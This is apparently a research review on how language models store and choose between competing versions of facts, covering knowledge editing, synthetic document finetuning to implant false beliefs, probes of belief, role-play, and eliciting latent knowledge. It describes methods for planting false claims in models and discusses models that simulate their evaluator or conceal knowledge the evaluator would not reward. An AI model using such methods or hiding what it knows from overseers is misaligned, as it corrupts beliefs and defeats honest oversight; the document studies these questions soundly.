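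Edits can also fade. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) finds that edited facts survive later training less well than facts from a model's original training. It suggests this is because the model learned the original facts from many differently worded texts and distributed them over more layers. The old answer does not always return when an edit fades. In one example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), a model edited to answer Philadelphia instead of Paris answered London after further training on other material.

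Deleted facts can partly return as well. In an experiment described in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers cut connections in a small model, Qwen2 0.5B, to delete its knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. The typical probability of the right answer fell from about 95% to 0.01%, then rose to about 0.8% after they deleted two unrelated concepts. The recovery was small, but it means that the first deletion had not removed everything the model needed to produce the answer.

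### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning changes the data a model is trained on instead of targeting particular weights. A developer describes a world in which some claim is true and has a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The developer then trains the target model to predict these documents, as in its original training. To teach a convention, the documents could include worked problems, lecture notes and exam answers that all use the chemist's version of the first law. The formula and the sign of W would then change together, because no document would combine one convention's formula with the other's sign.

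The main test of this method is by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They measured belief depth, or how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

- Generalization is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that do not mention it. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model should write code for a smart oven accordingly, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
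- Robustness is whether the claim survives challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
- Similarity to ordinary knowledge is whether probes that separate true statements from false ones also classify the implanted claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods on 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. The first put the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 documents per claim and the same number of ordinary web pages.

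Both prompting and training on synthetic documents made the models use most claims in indirectly related tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting only one aspect of a claim. When challenged, the models often abandoned claims from the prompt but usually defended those learned from synthetic documents. In a test of six claims on Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

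An appendix to *Believe It or Not* suggests why AlphaEdit did badly. The method takes its key from the model's state at the last token of the subject, but that state also contains information about the preceding words in the sentence. In a complicated sentence, the edit may attach the new object to the surrounding wording instead of the subject. The symbol W would be especially difficult because its meaning depends entirely on the surrounding text.

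Training did not fully instill claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The old version was still available, and the wording of the task determined which version the model used. Training worked well, however, for plausible claims about events, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a new league. The higher the probability a model gave the false answer before training, the better the training worked, and this explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

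The evidence from probes is less clear. Standard probes classified most claims as true, whether they came from the prompt or from synthetic documents. They also classified the original facts as false. But the prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure, so a claim can pass this test without having replaced the original fact. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false claims on topics they had not seen. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before that. These results do not prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes identified, because the probes may have picked up on the style of the documents, which contained unusually many words for surprise.

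Implanting a claim usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Using more varied documents hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions but greatly improved their indirect use of the claim. Citing more credible people and institutions made no difference. Models in an earlier experiment had favoured newspapers over novels, but those sources contradicted each other, while here all the documents agreed.

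These results suggest that training a model to use the chemist's sign would be easy, since any current model already gives it a substantial probability. They don't show whether the physicist's sign would survive, because all the claims were false and the researchers wanted the model to give up the true version, not keep it for another setting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained this way may still be playing a role, or may hold the claim only in some contexts. There is some evidence against simple pretence, since a model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning, whereas the trained models mostly held on to the claim.

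### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

A new version is useful only if related answers change with it. Experiments on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, tested this by implanting three false claims, each in a separate copy of the model. A probe then estimated how strongly each copy represented certain statements as true. These were the implanted claim, 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, and 20 unrelated statements.

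One claim gave wrong instructions for baking cakes. In the smaller model, the probe's estimate for this claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average estimate for related statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the estimate for the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for related statements barely changed. The effect of another claim, that the results of calculations depend on where they are done, spread to related statements in both models. Changes spread more reliably in the smaller model, but more of its unrelated beliefs changed too.

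Training on false claims also made it harder for the probe to tell true statements from false ones in general. In the larger model, the gap between its average estimates for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the kind of text was unfamiliar, and not only because the text was false.

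*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examined how far such training affects later tasks. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions on these topics, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in later tasks. Training on conversations in which people expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect the model's behaviour in a later task, a test of gender bias.

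This seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues, whose models used implanted claims in practical tasks. But a program for a smart oven has to set a temperature, so the false claim about cakes directly determines part of the program. A fact about factory farming does not determine what a model should do in the same way, because someone who learns it still has to decide how much it matters.

Højmark and Scheurer of the safety organization Apollo Research describe a related problem in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026). Their models could state an implanted fact when asked but often ignored it during a task. Writing documents that resembled the task helped. For example, a general document about European regulators preferring cautious programming might have no effect on a model rewriting a program in TypeScript. A document about what the regulators require in TypeScript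 programs was more likely to work. A model trained on chemistry lectures might likewise recite the chemist's sign convention but still use the physicist's sign when it writes a simulation.

### Training on updated guidelines

Medical guidelines are a more realistic case, because the new version is correct and the old one really existed. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 4B on current cancer recommendations that it had previously rejected. They presented the same recommendations in four formats: giving short answers, filling in blanks, selecting from a list, and matching several patients to a shared list of answers. They then tested how well the model staged 1,992 real cancers under current rules.

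Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% with the matching format and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the others. Huang and colleagues think matching works best because the model has to distinguish between similar recommendations side by side. AlphaEdit raised accuracy only to 57.9%, and it reduced the model's score on a general test of conversations with doctors from 0.247 to 0.087. With the matching format, that score rose slightly.

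The most informative results on competing versions are for lung cancer, whose guidelines change several times a year. Only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, an older test, still agree with the current guideline. The table compares the original model with the one trained in the matching format.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer staging, current rules | 44.8% | 58.4% |
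| Lung cancer questions, largely outdated answers | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| Liver cancer questions, mostly current answers | 63.1% | 82.1% |

All the updated models scored lower than the original on the outdated lung cancer answers. This alone is weak evidence that they had adopted the new guidance, because AlphaEdit also lowered that score while barely improving staging. With the matching format, however, scores rose on both sets of current answers and fell on the outdated ones, so the model had probably changed its default rather than suffered general damage. Huang and colleagues did not ask the models what the older guideline recommended, so the results don't show whether the models had forgotten it or could still recall it on request.

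### Learning when each version applies

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied how a model comes to keep several versions and choose between them. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. When the biographies were dated and presented in random order, the models learned to answer correctly for different years. When each person's biographies were presented in chronological order, the models learned the latest details and forgot the earlier ones, even though every biography stated its year.

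Their explanation is that a model learns to use a cue only if the cue helps it predict the text it is currently training on. They measure the benefit as

R = (lowest possible loss without the cue) − (lowest possible loss with the cue)

Suppose half the texts about the first law in a stretch of training are from physics and half are from chemistry. A model that ignores the field does best by giving each sign a probability of 0.5, so its loss on the sign is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. A model that uses the field can reduce this loss to 0, so R = 0.69. But if the stretch contains only chemistry texts, a model can reach a loss of 0 by always predicting the chemist's sign, so R = 0. When a developer trains only on chemistry documents, learning that the sign depends on the field therefore does not lower the model's loss.

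Mixing old and new material avoids this. Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and presented the recent ones in order, which produced models that retained both the history and the current details. They repeated this with invented software tools whose web addresses and other settings changed between numbered versions. The models answered 98–99% of questions about the latest version correctly and retained information about older ones. This also worked when the researchers started with a trained model and repeated the older versions while teaching the new ones. However, models that had learned all the years equally well needed more training to learn a later change than models trained in chronological order, which needed 27–58% fewer steps.

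Training a model on new text does not always make it forget what it learned from older text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued training six models on text from after their original data ended and found little forgetting. But much of what such text adds is new information, which may not conflict with anything the model already knows.

A less successful attempt shows that storing two versions is easier than choosing between them. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) taught a 3-billion-parameter model facts that later changed, such as a user's preference for Boston and then Seattle. They fed the current time into the model's layers as numbers rather than words. In early tests at times used in training, the model nearly always gave the appropriate answer a higher probability than the other one. They then had it write answers for a time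 seven days after a fact was recorded, an interval they had left out of training. It did not answer both the "before" and "after" questions correctly for any of the 62 facts. With the full dated history in the prompt, the same base model got 59 of the 62 right.

These results may differ from Zhao and Zhu's because of the cue. In Zhao and Zhu's work, the year or version number appeared in the text and the facts appeared many times, while Siavoshian and colleagues' model had to learn what a new numerical signal meant and determine which fact was valid. A convention is closer to the software example, because words such as "chemistry" already appear in the text.

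A third approach states the version in the prompt and trains the model to accept it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about false claims, each document preceded by a tag stating its claim, so that it would treat any claim in the tag as its own knowledge. On claims not used in training, the model did this without mentioning the tag in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, it gave up these claims more easily than a model trained on documents about a single claim.

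At the chosen training speed, the model did not treat the claims as true when the tag was absent. At two higher speeds, it did. Training on the same documents can therefore make a model use a version only when cued or adopt it everywhere, depending on how strongly each training step changes the weights. Someone adding a second convention would have to ask the model questions without the cue to see which had happened.

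The tests in these studies differ in how well they separate the three outcomes.

| Test after training | Old version erased | Old version harder to reach | Both kept, each with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with no cue | New answer | New answer | The model's default |
| Question that names the old version | New answer or a guess | Usually the new answer or a guess | Old answer |
| Undoing part of the change to the weights | Old answer does not return | Old answer may return | Old answer was already available |

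Most studies of editing and updating use questions with no cue. If the new version is the default, these questions cannot show whether the old one was erased or survives. Holmov and colleagues used a mask to restore some of the old answers, so those had not been erased. The answers that the mask did not restore were not necessarily erased either, since a different intervention might restore them. Belief depth measures how firmly a model holds the new version, not whether the old one survives.

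Nobody appears to have taught a model a second scientific convention while testing that it kept the first. The work on software versions comes closest, because a web address, like a sign convention, is an arbitrary choice that can differ between versions without either being wrong. But each setting was independent, so a model could learn them one by one, whereas the parts of a sign convention have to agree with each other. A proper test would train a model on a mix of new chemistry documents and familiar physics ones, then ask for the formula, the sign of W and the change in internal energy under each cue. Answers of 140 J would show that the model had learned both conventions but not how to keep them separate.

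## Does a model that answers by context have consistent beliefs?

A model trained on both conventions for the first law of thermodynamics may give W = +40 J to a physicist and W = −40 J to a chemist. These answers are consistent because both describe the same gas pushing the same piston. They would contradict each other if the model told the physicist that the gas gained 60 J and the chemist that it gained 140 J. A researcher needs a way to tell these cases apart before asking what a model believes.

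### Translate first, then compare

Let T be a rule that translates answers from convention A into convention B. A model is consistent across the two conventions when

T(answer in A) = answer in B

If A is the physicist's convention and B the chemist's, T reverses the sign of the work W and leaves the heat Q and the energy change ΔU unchanged. The table applies this test to three invented models. Each model gets the same question (100 J of heat in, 40 J of work done by the gas) once with a physics cue and once with a chemistry cue.

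| Answer with the physics cue | Answer with the chemistry cue | Consistent after translation? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = +40 J, ΔU = 60 J | W = −40 J, ΔU = 60 J | Yes | Both |
| W = +40 J, ΔU = 60 J | W = +40 J, ΔU = 140 J | No | Physics only |
| W = −40 J, ΔU = 140 J | W = +40 J, ΔU = 140 J | Yes | Neither |

The third model used the wrong sign both times, so its errors match after translation. A researcher therefore also has to check that the formula, W and ΔU are consistent within each answer.

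The test also applies to sampled answers. If a model gives +40 J in 90% of its answers to the physics question, it should give −40 J in about 90% of its answers to the chemistry question. A model that ignores the cue and gives +40 J 90% of the time on both questions fails, although it would score higher on a test that rewarded identical answers.

Rules that hold only for a particular time or place can be reconciled by stating the time or place, without translating one rule into another. A model can accept both a 2011 review's conclusion about a treatment and a different conclusion from 2019 without contradicting itself. But a difference in dates does not make every change of answer consistent, and it cannot justify the changes in GPT-5's answers about medical guidelines, which follow no pattern.

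### Why Bohr's atom has no exact translation

If T is exact, translating an answer into the other convention and back returns the original. No such rule connects Bohr's model of the atom with Schrödinger's. We could replace Schrödinger's probability cloud with the electron's most probable distance from the nucleus, which for hydrogen's lowest state gives Bohr's 0.053 nanometres. But we couldn't recover the cloud from that distance, because many clouds have the same one. This replacement also gives no path for the electron, since the cloud doesn't contain one.

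The two models even disagree on questions that both can answer. The chance of finding the electron more than 0.053 nanometres from the nucleus is zero in Bohr's model and 5e⁻², or about 68%, in Schrödinger's. Each answer follows from its model, and no change of definition reconciles them.

A weaker test suits simplified models better. Within the simplified model's limits, the two answers should agree to within a tolerance ε that the researcher sets beforehand:

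|simplified answer − advanced answer| ≤ ε

The simplified account of the atom, with electrons in orbits, and the advanced account, with electron clouds, agree on hydrogen's ground-state energy of −13.6 electronvolts at any tolerance. Outside the limits of the simplified account, the two should give different answers, and a consistent language model should follow the advanced account unless the question calls for the simplified one. It should also recognize, when asked, that the simplified account fails there. A language model could pass this test while describing orbits to 14-year-olds and clouds to undergraduates. The result depends on where the researcher sets the limits.

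### What would count as a belief?

These tests show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether the model believes anything. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in defining belief by behaviour alone. On this definition, a model believes a statement if it consistently produces that statement, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. If two answers use different conventions, they have to be translated into the same one before they can be checked for agreement. Yetman (2024), in *Representation in Large Language Models*, objects that behaviour is not enough to determine what a system represents, because different internal representations can produce the same performance.

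Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the representation is mostly true, at least on questions whose answers the model should know.
- Coherence: the representation roughly obeys logic and does not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
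- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, so that altering it changes the answers in the expected way.

Accuracy and coherence are each too weak a requirement by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers selected for accuracy. On a collection of common facts, their accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone cannot distinguish "true" from "believed by most Westerners", since both can be perfectly coherent.

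The coherence requirement already includes something like the translation test. Herrmann and Levinstein want a model to believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" to the same degree, and the two values of W are related in the same way. The accuracy requirement is harder to apply because it needs unambiguous statements, and "W = +40 J" is ambiguous unless the sentence also defines W. A probe that classified "W = +40 J" as true in a physics text and false in a chemistry text would not have found a contradiction, because the sentence means something different in each.

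The main weakness of these criteria is that they depend partly on researchers' tools. If current probes find several separate signals for truth and a better method later finds a single one, the model will have become more uniform by these criteria even though its weights haven't changed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this because they want to know when it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model. This dependence on tools is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the model believed all along.

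A more sceptical view is that models have no clear-cut beliefs, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. One tendency might be to state a claim, another to use it in a calculation and a third to defend it. A model can have one of these tendencies without another. In *Believe It or Not*, for example, a model solved problems with a false law of gravity but could still identify the law as false.

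Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that knowing some of a model's answers can help a great deal in predicting the others, which would not be the case if the model had only unrelated tendencies. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet.

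They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief in each case. For a yes-or-no decision, they used

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants for each question. The constants allow a model to require more confidence for one decision than for another. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, they also remained accurate for kinds of decision and areas that the researchers had not used to fit the constants. Less capable models were much less predictable.

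This is good evidence that the best models' answers don't come from unrelated tendencies. A sceptic could still reply that training has only made many separate tendencies agree, so that one number summarizes them. Smolin and Wilder judge a belief by how well it predicts behaviour, so for them that may be enough to count as a belief. But their 16 questions differed in format and never cued a different version of the facts. A model could act on the same degree of belief about a patient's kidneys across all 16 and still change its answer when a prompt suggested another year, textbook or role.

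### One believer with several maps

Philosophers have a theory for people whose answers also depend on context. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he never used all three at once. Lewis concluded that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent and each active in different situations. When he noticed the conflict, he changed his mind about both directions.

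*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) compares such a mind to an atlas from which a person selects a map for each occasion. Egan argues that this explains more than a single inconsistent set of beliefs would. Lewis behaved like someone with one sensible map in some places and another elsewhere, not like someone who thought Princeton had an impossible geometry. Two maps can also guide one person at the same time, as when a chess player plays well while giving terrible advice. The treatment plans that combined British terms with American criteria might be a similar case in a language model.

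Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a mind with an access table, which lists the information available under each condition. Their example is Jack, who can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but cannot name the person in apartment 23-H. A simple yes or no to whether Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H would wrongly predict his response to one of the two questions. Language models show the same pattern in the reversal curse, and an access table could record it without specifying how a model stores the fact.

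Lewis's account also explains what goes wrong in a hybrid. He wrote that people avoid trouble with inconsistent fragments by not reasoning from mixtures of them, because a conclusion drawn from two fragments may be true in neither. The answer of 140 J is an example.

Even so, the two sign conventions are not a case of fragmented belief. Lewis treats ambiguity separately. In his view, an ambiguous sentence is strictly neither true nor false, although each of its meanings may be. "W = +40 J" is ambiguous in this way. Once the speaker defines W, the disagreement disappears without anyone changing their mind, whereas Lewis had to change his about Nassau Street. Fragmentation better describes a model that endorses an outdated recommendation as current in some conversations and rejects it in others.

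In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that the theory is empty. On this theory, a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active, but the only account of "active" is that the fragment is guiding what the person does. The theory therefore amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it. Norby adds that the theory cannot separate belief from mere acceptance. Someone who hears "the man with the gold tooth stole my hat" may talk as if the tooth were gold, just to keep the conversation going, while knowing that it is not.

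Elga and Rayo answer the first charge by limiting how finely a theorist may divide the conditions. The access table has to capture as much of the person's behaviour as possible while staying systematic enough to reveal a pattern. By that standard, fragments are sometimes informative about language models. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, for example, grouping the sources predicted how the model would treat an operator that a new source had not yet used. But an access table for GPT-5's answers about guidelines in different years would often just list the answers.

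A person with fragmented beliefs also has reason to connect them. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo develop a decision theory in which rational people often follow trains of thought that make their state of mind more unified. For a language model, this would mean comparing the old and new guidelines and working out which is current, but it would not require choosing one sign for W.

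Norby's second charge, about acceptance, is harder to answer because a model that plays along with a user's claim may produce the same text as one that believes it. Examining the model's internal state may not settle the matter, since that state can also change during a conversation.

### When "factual" reverses during a conversation

In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's internal representation of what is factual stays the same over a conversation (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*). They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from 2025. They wrote yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No". They then trained a probe to tell the factual answer from the false one using the model's internal state at the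 answer word. The training set included general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and questions about the model's identity.

They summarized the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(false answer)]

A higher score means the probe rates an answer as more factual. The total is the factual answer's score minus the false answer's, summed over all the questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, that question contributes 5, or −5 if the scores are swapped. A negative total means that, overall, the probe rates the false answers as more factual.

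Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin turned negative, but the probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which one was true. They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify the true answer whether or not the prompt asked for reversed answers.

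They then replayed two conversations as if the model had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The model's own answers also changed, as this table of their accuracy shows.

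| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret because there is no dispute about whether a model is a god. The researchers counted it as factual for the model to deny having conscious experiences, even though whether models have them is disputed.

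The margin reversed in much the same way when the team held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, so the change did not depend on replaying another model's words. The margin also reversed in most of the layers where the probe could reliably detect factuality. Another method, which finds a direction for truth without labelled examples, often did worse than chance after the conversations, sometimes even on general questions.

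The representation changed little in several conditions. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun hardly moved the margin. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested one had more effect, but much less than the conversations did. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals than the largest version, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, possibly because it was worse at using the conversation. Another model, Qwen3 14B, also reversed on opposite day, but it initially answered too many questions about consciousness wrongly for the team to test it on the longer conversations.

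Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. Their main probes read the model's state after it received an answer, so these probes cannot show that the changed representation caused the model's answers. In a separate experiment, the team altered the state just before the answer. The same change pushed the model towards "yes" on chakras questions in an empty context but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation.

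### A changed belief or a changed role?

One reading is that the conversation changed what Gemma believed, since the answers and the internal state changed together and the probe had learned to ignore simple instructions to reverse answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) would support this reading, because it counts any change in a model's stated belief or choice of action after it has accumulated context as a belief shift. But by that definition, a user who writes "use the chemist's sign" changes a model's belief about W, even though the model's view of the gas stays the same. To separate a new belief from a new convention, the definition would need to translate the answers into the same convention before comparing them.

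Another reading is that Gemma tracked what counted as true for the speaker whose words it was continuing. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards this reading, and their best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the representation moved back and forth as the speakers alternated, which should not have happened if Gemma had been weighing the arguments. Joshi and colleagues' account of sources predicts this pattern, since a change of speaker changes which claims are likely to come next.

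The stories are weaker evidence because both explanations predict similar answers. A user who asks a question after a story is usually asking about the real world, so a model that tracks the speaker should return to ordinary facts, and a model with stable beliefs would not adopt the story's claims either. The evidence from corrections is mixed. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier statements about chakras, the margin moved substantially back towards the facts but did not fully recover. The margin for general questions also fell, although the answers to them remained about 95% accurate. A clean change of role would have fully restored the margin for chakras without changing the margin for general questions.

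On balance, the evidence favours a change of role in these conversations, with some effects that outlast it. Norby draws a similar contrast between belief and acceptance. On the ordinary view of belief that Norby defends, someone who believes a claim acts on it across a wide range of circumstances, not only in the conversation where it came up. A stronger test would give Gemma a task within the chakras conversation that has nothing to do with the role, such as checking a medical leaflet. If it still relied on the claims about chakras, a change of role would be a less convincing explanation. Researchers test belief depth after training in a similar way.

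The disagreement also depends on what holds the belief. Gemma's weights did not change during the conversation, so a belief that belonged to the weights could not have changed. Smolin and Wilder consider two other possible holders, the model in a particular conversation and the persona it is playing. In one experiment, they let a model begin reasoning about a case, made several copies that continued from the same point, and compared the copies' beliefs. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to one conversation instead of to the model as a whole. In that sense, the chakras conversation could contain a new belief that the model does not hold elsewhere.

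### Playing someone who died in 1962

A model that can adopt a role should also be able to keep the role's knowledge separate from its own. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to play people who had died. The paper defines "concept incongruence" as a clash between the limits of two concepts, as in a request to draw a unicorn with two horns. Asking a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, about a later president creates the same kind of clash, because the model knows something that Monroe could not have known.

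The researchers had four models play each of 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about US presidents. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly. In a role, they rarely declined to answer questions about presidents who took office after the figure's death. Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano each declined less than 3% of the time. Llama often declined and answered in the same reply. Playing Marie Curie, one model first said it did not know the 46th president, then named Joe Biden, citing Curie's husband.

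Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the right behaviour is debatable, since some users might want Monroe to know about the present. But a role should not make answers about presidents less accurate, whichever behaviour the user wants. When the models did answer, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points in Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, and very slightly in Claude. Accuracy also fell when the models played living people, so the clash with a date of death cannot fully explain the drop.

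Probes suggested that the role affected how the models represented time. In Llama, a probe classified whether a historical figure was dead with nearly 100% accuracy outside the role and about 85% within it. Another probe estimated the years of presidential terms, and its typical error rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years when Llama played a role, although the order of events stayed almost the same. Bai and colleagues conclude that role-play shifts a model's internal timeline and that this shift causes the wrong answers.

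Their results on artworks fit that explanation less well. Llama's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about release dates fell from 85.0% to 38.6% when it played a role, but the probe's typical error rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years, which is hardly enough to cause such a large fall. Many of the people it played had also died before some of the works appeared, so Llama may sometimes have answered "no" because the person could not have known the work. The researchers would have marked such answers wrong even though they fit the role.

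The models kept to the role's limits much better when Bai and colleagues gave them the person's year of death and told them to compare it with the date of the event before answering. Llama then declined about 94% of the questions about events after the person's death, up from 18.7%, and mixed replies became rare. However, Llama and Gemma also became less reliable about what the role should know. When they did answer, their accuracy fell by a further 6.5 and 8.1 points.

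## What can an overseer conclude from a model's answers and internal states?

The researchers who tested role-play knew who was president in each year, so they could tell when a role made a model's answers worse. But an overseer (anyone responsible for checking a model's work) often doesn't know the right answer and hopes to learn it from the model. The overseer can ask the model directly, read its internal state with a probe, compare its answers to related questions, or read its written reasoning. Each kind of evidence is harder to interpret when the model has stored several versions of a concept.

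### What the model knows, or what its evaluator would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each action, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might lead to a fake diamond or a doctored camera feed, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out what would happen. Its developers would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond would still be there. They can train it to answer such questions about scenes that people fully understand, and hope that it also answers honestly about other scenes.

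Two ways of answering would score perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" converts the system's internal representation of events into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead a person, and the training scenes include no such cases. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

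The same ambiguity arises when a model stores several versions of a concept. Suppose a teacher who knows only Bohr's atom grades a language model that has also learned Schrödinger's. The human simulator and the direct translator both give −13.6 electronvolts for hydrogen's lowest energy. If the teacher asks how far the electron is from the nucleus, the human simulator gives a fixed 0.053 nanometres, while the direct translator describes a range of distances. Simulating the evaluator does little harm when only sign conventions differ, because the evaluator's sign for W is correct under the evaluator's definition. But if a doctor remembers only the old edition of a medical guideline, the model would repeat the old advice, which could harm a patient.

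Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this problem into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the model observes)

for every other possible answer ŷ, where P stands for the model's own probabilities. They show that honest and truthful answers coincide for a capable enough model with enough information, so rewarding correct answers looks like a sensible way to train honesty.

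Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training on an evaluator's marks. If the marks contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every model that earns the best possible marks in all situations simulates the evaluator. Even if the marks contain no mistakes during training, training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method does not favour one model over another when both perform equally well. The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not estimate how often training fails. It also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as inspecting internal states.

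The proofs assume that the model and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. Conflicting versions break both assumptions. "What is W?" could refer to either of two quantities until someone defines W. "What path does the electron follow?" refers to something that exists in Bohr's model but not in Schrödinger's. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer to such a question would be. A good answer would probably have to explain that the question presupposes Bohr's model.

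### Teaching, default or concealment

If a language model writes that hydrogen's electron circles the nucleus at 0.053 nanometres, it may have chosen a simple account to suit a young reader, or defaulted to one because nothing in the prompt pointed to the advanced account. It may also be concealing the advanced account, even though the question called for it, because the evaluator would accept the simpler one. The answer is the same in all three cases, so an overseer has to vary the question to find out which applies.

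Asking for the advanced account directly shows only whether the language model has it. If it doesn't, the simplified answer was the best it could do. A better way to test whether the simplified answer was a default is to add a neighbouring question that needs Schrödinger's model, as McKagan's exam did. If the main answer changes although the reader and the task are the same, the language model probably gave its first answer because a cue was missing.

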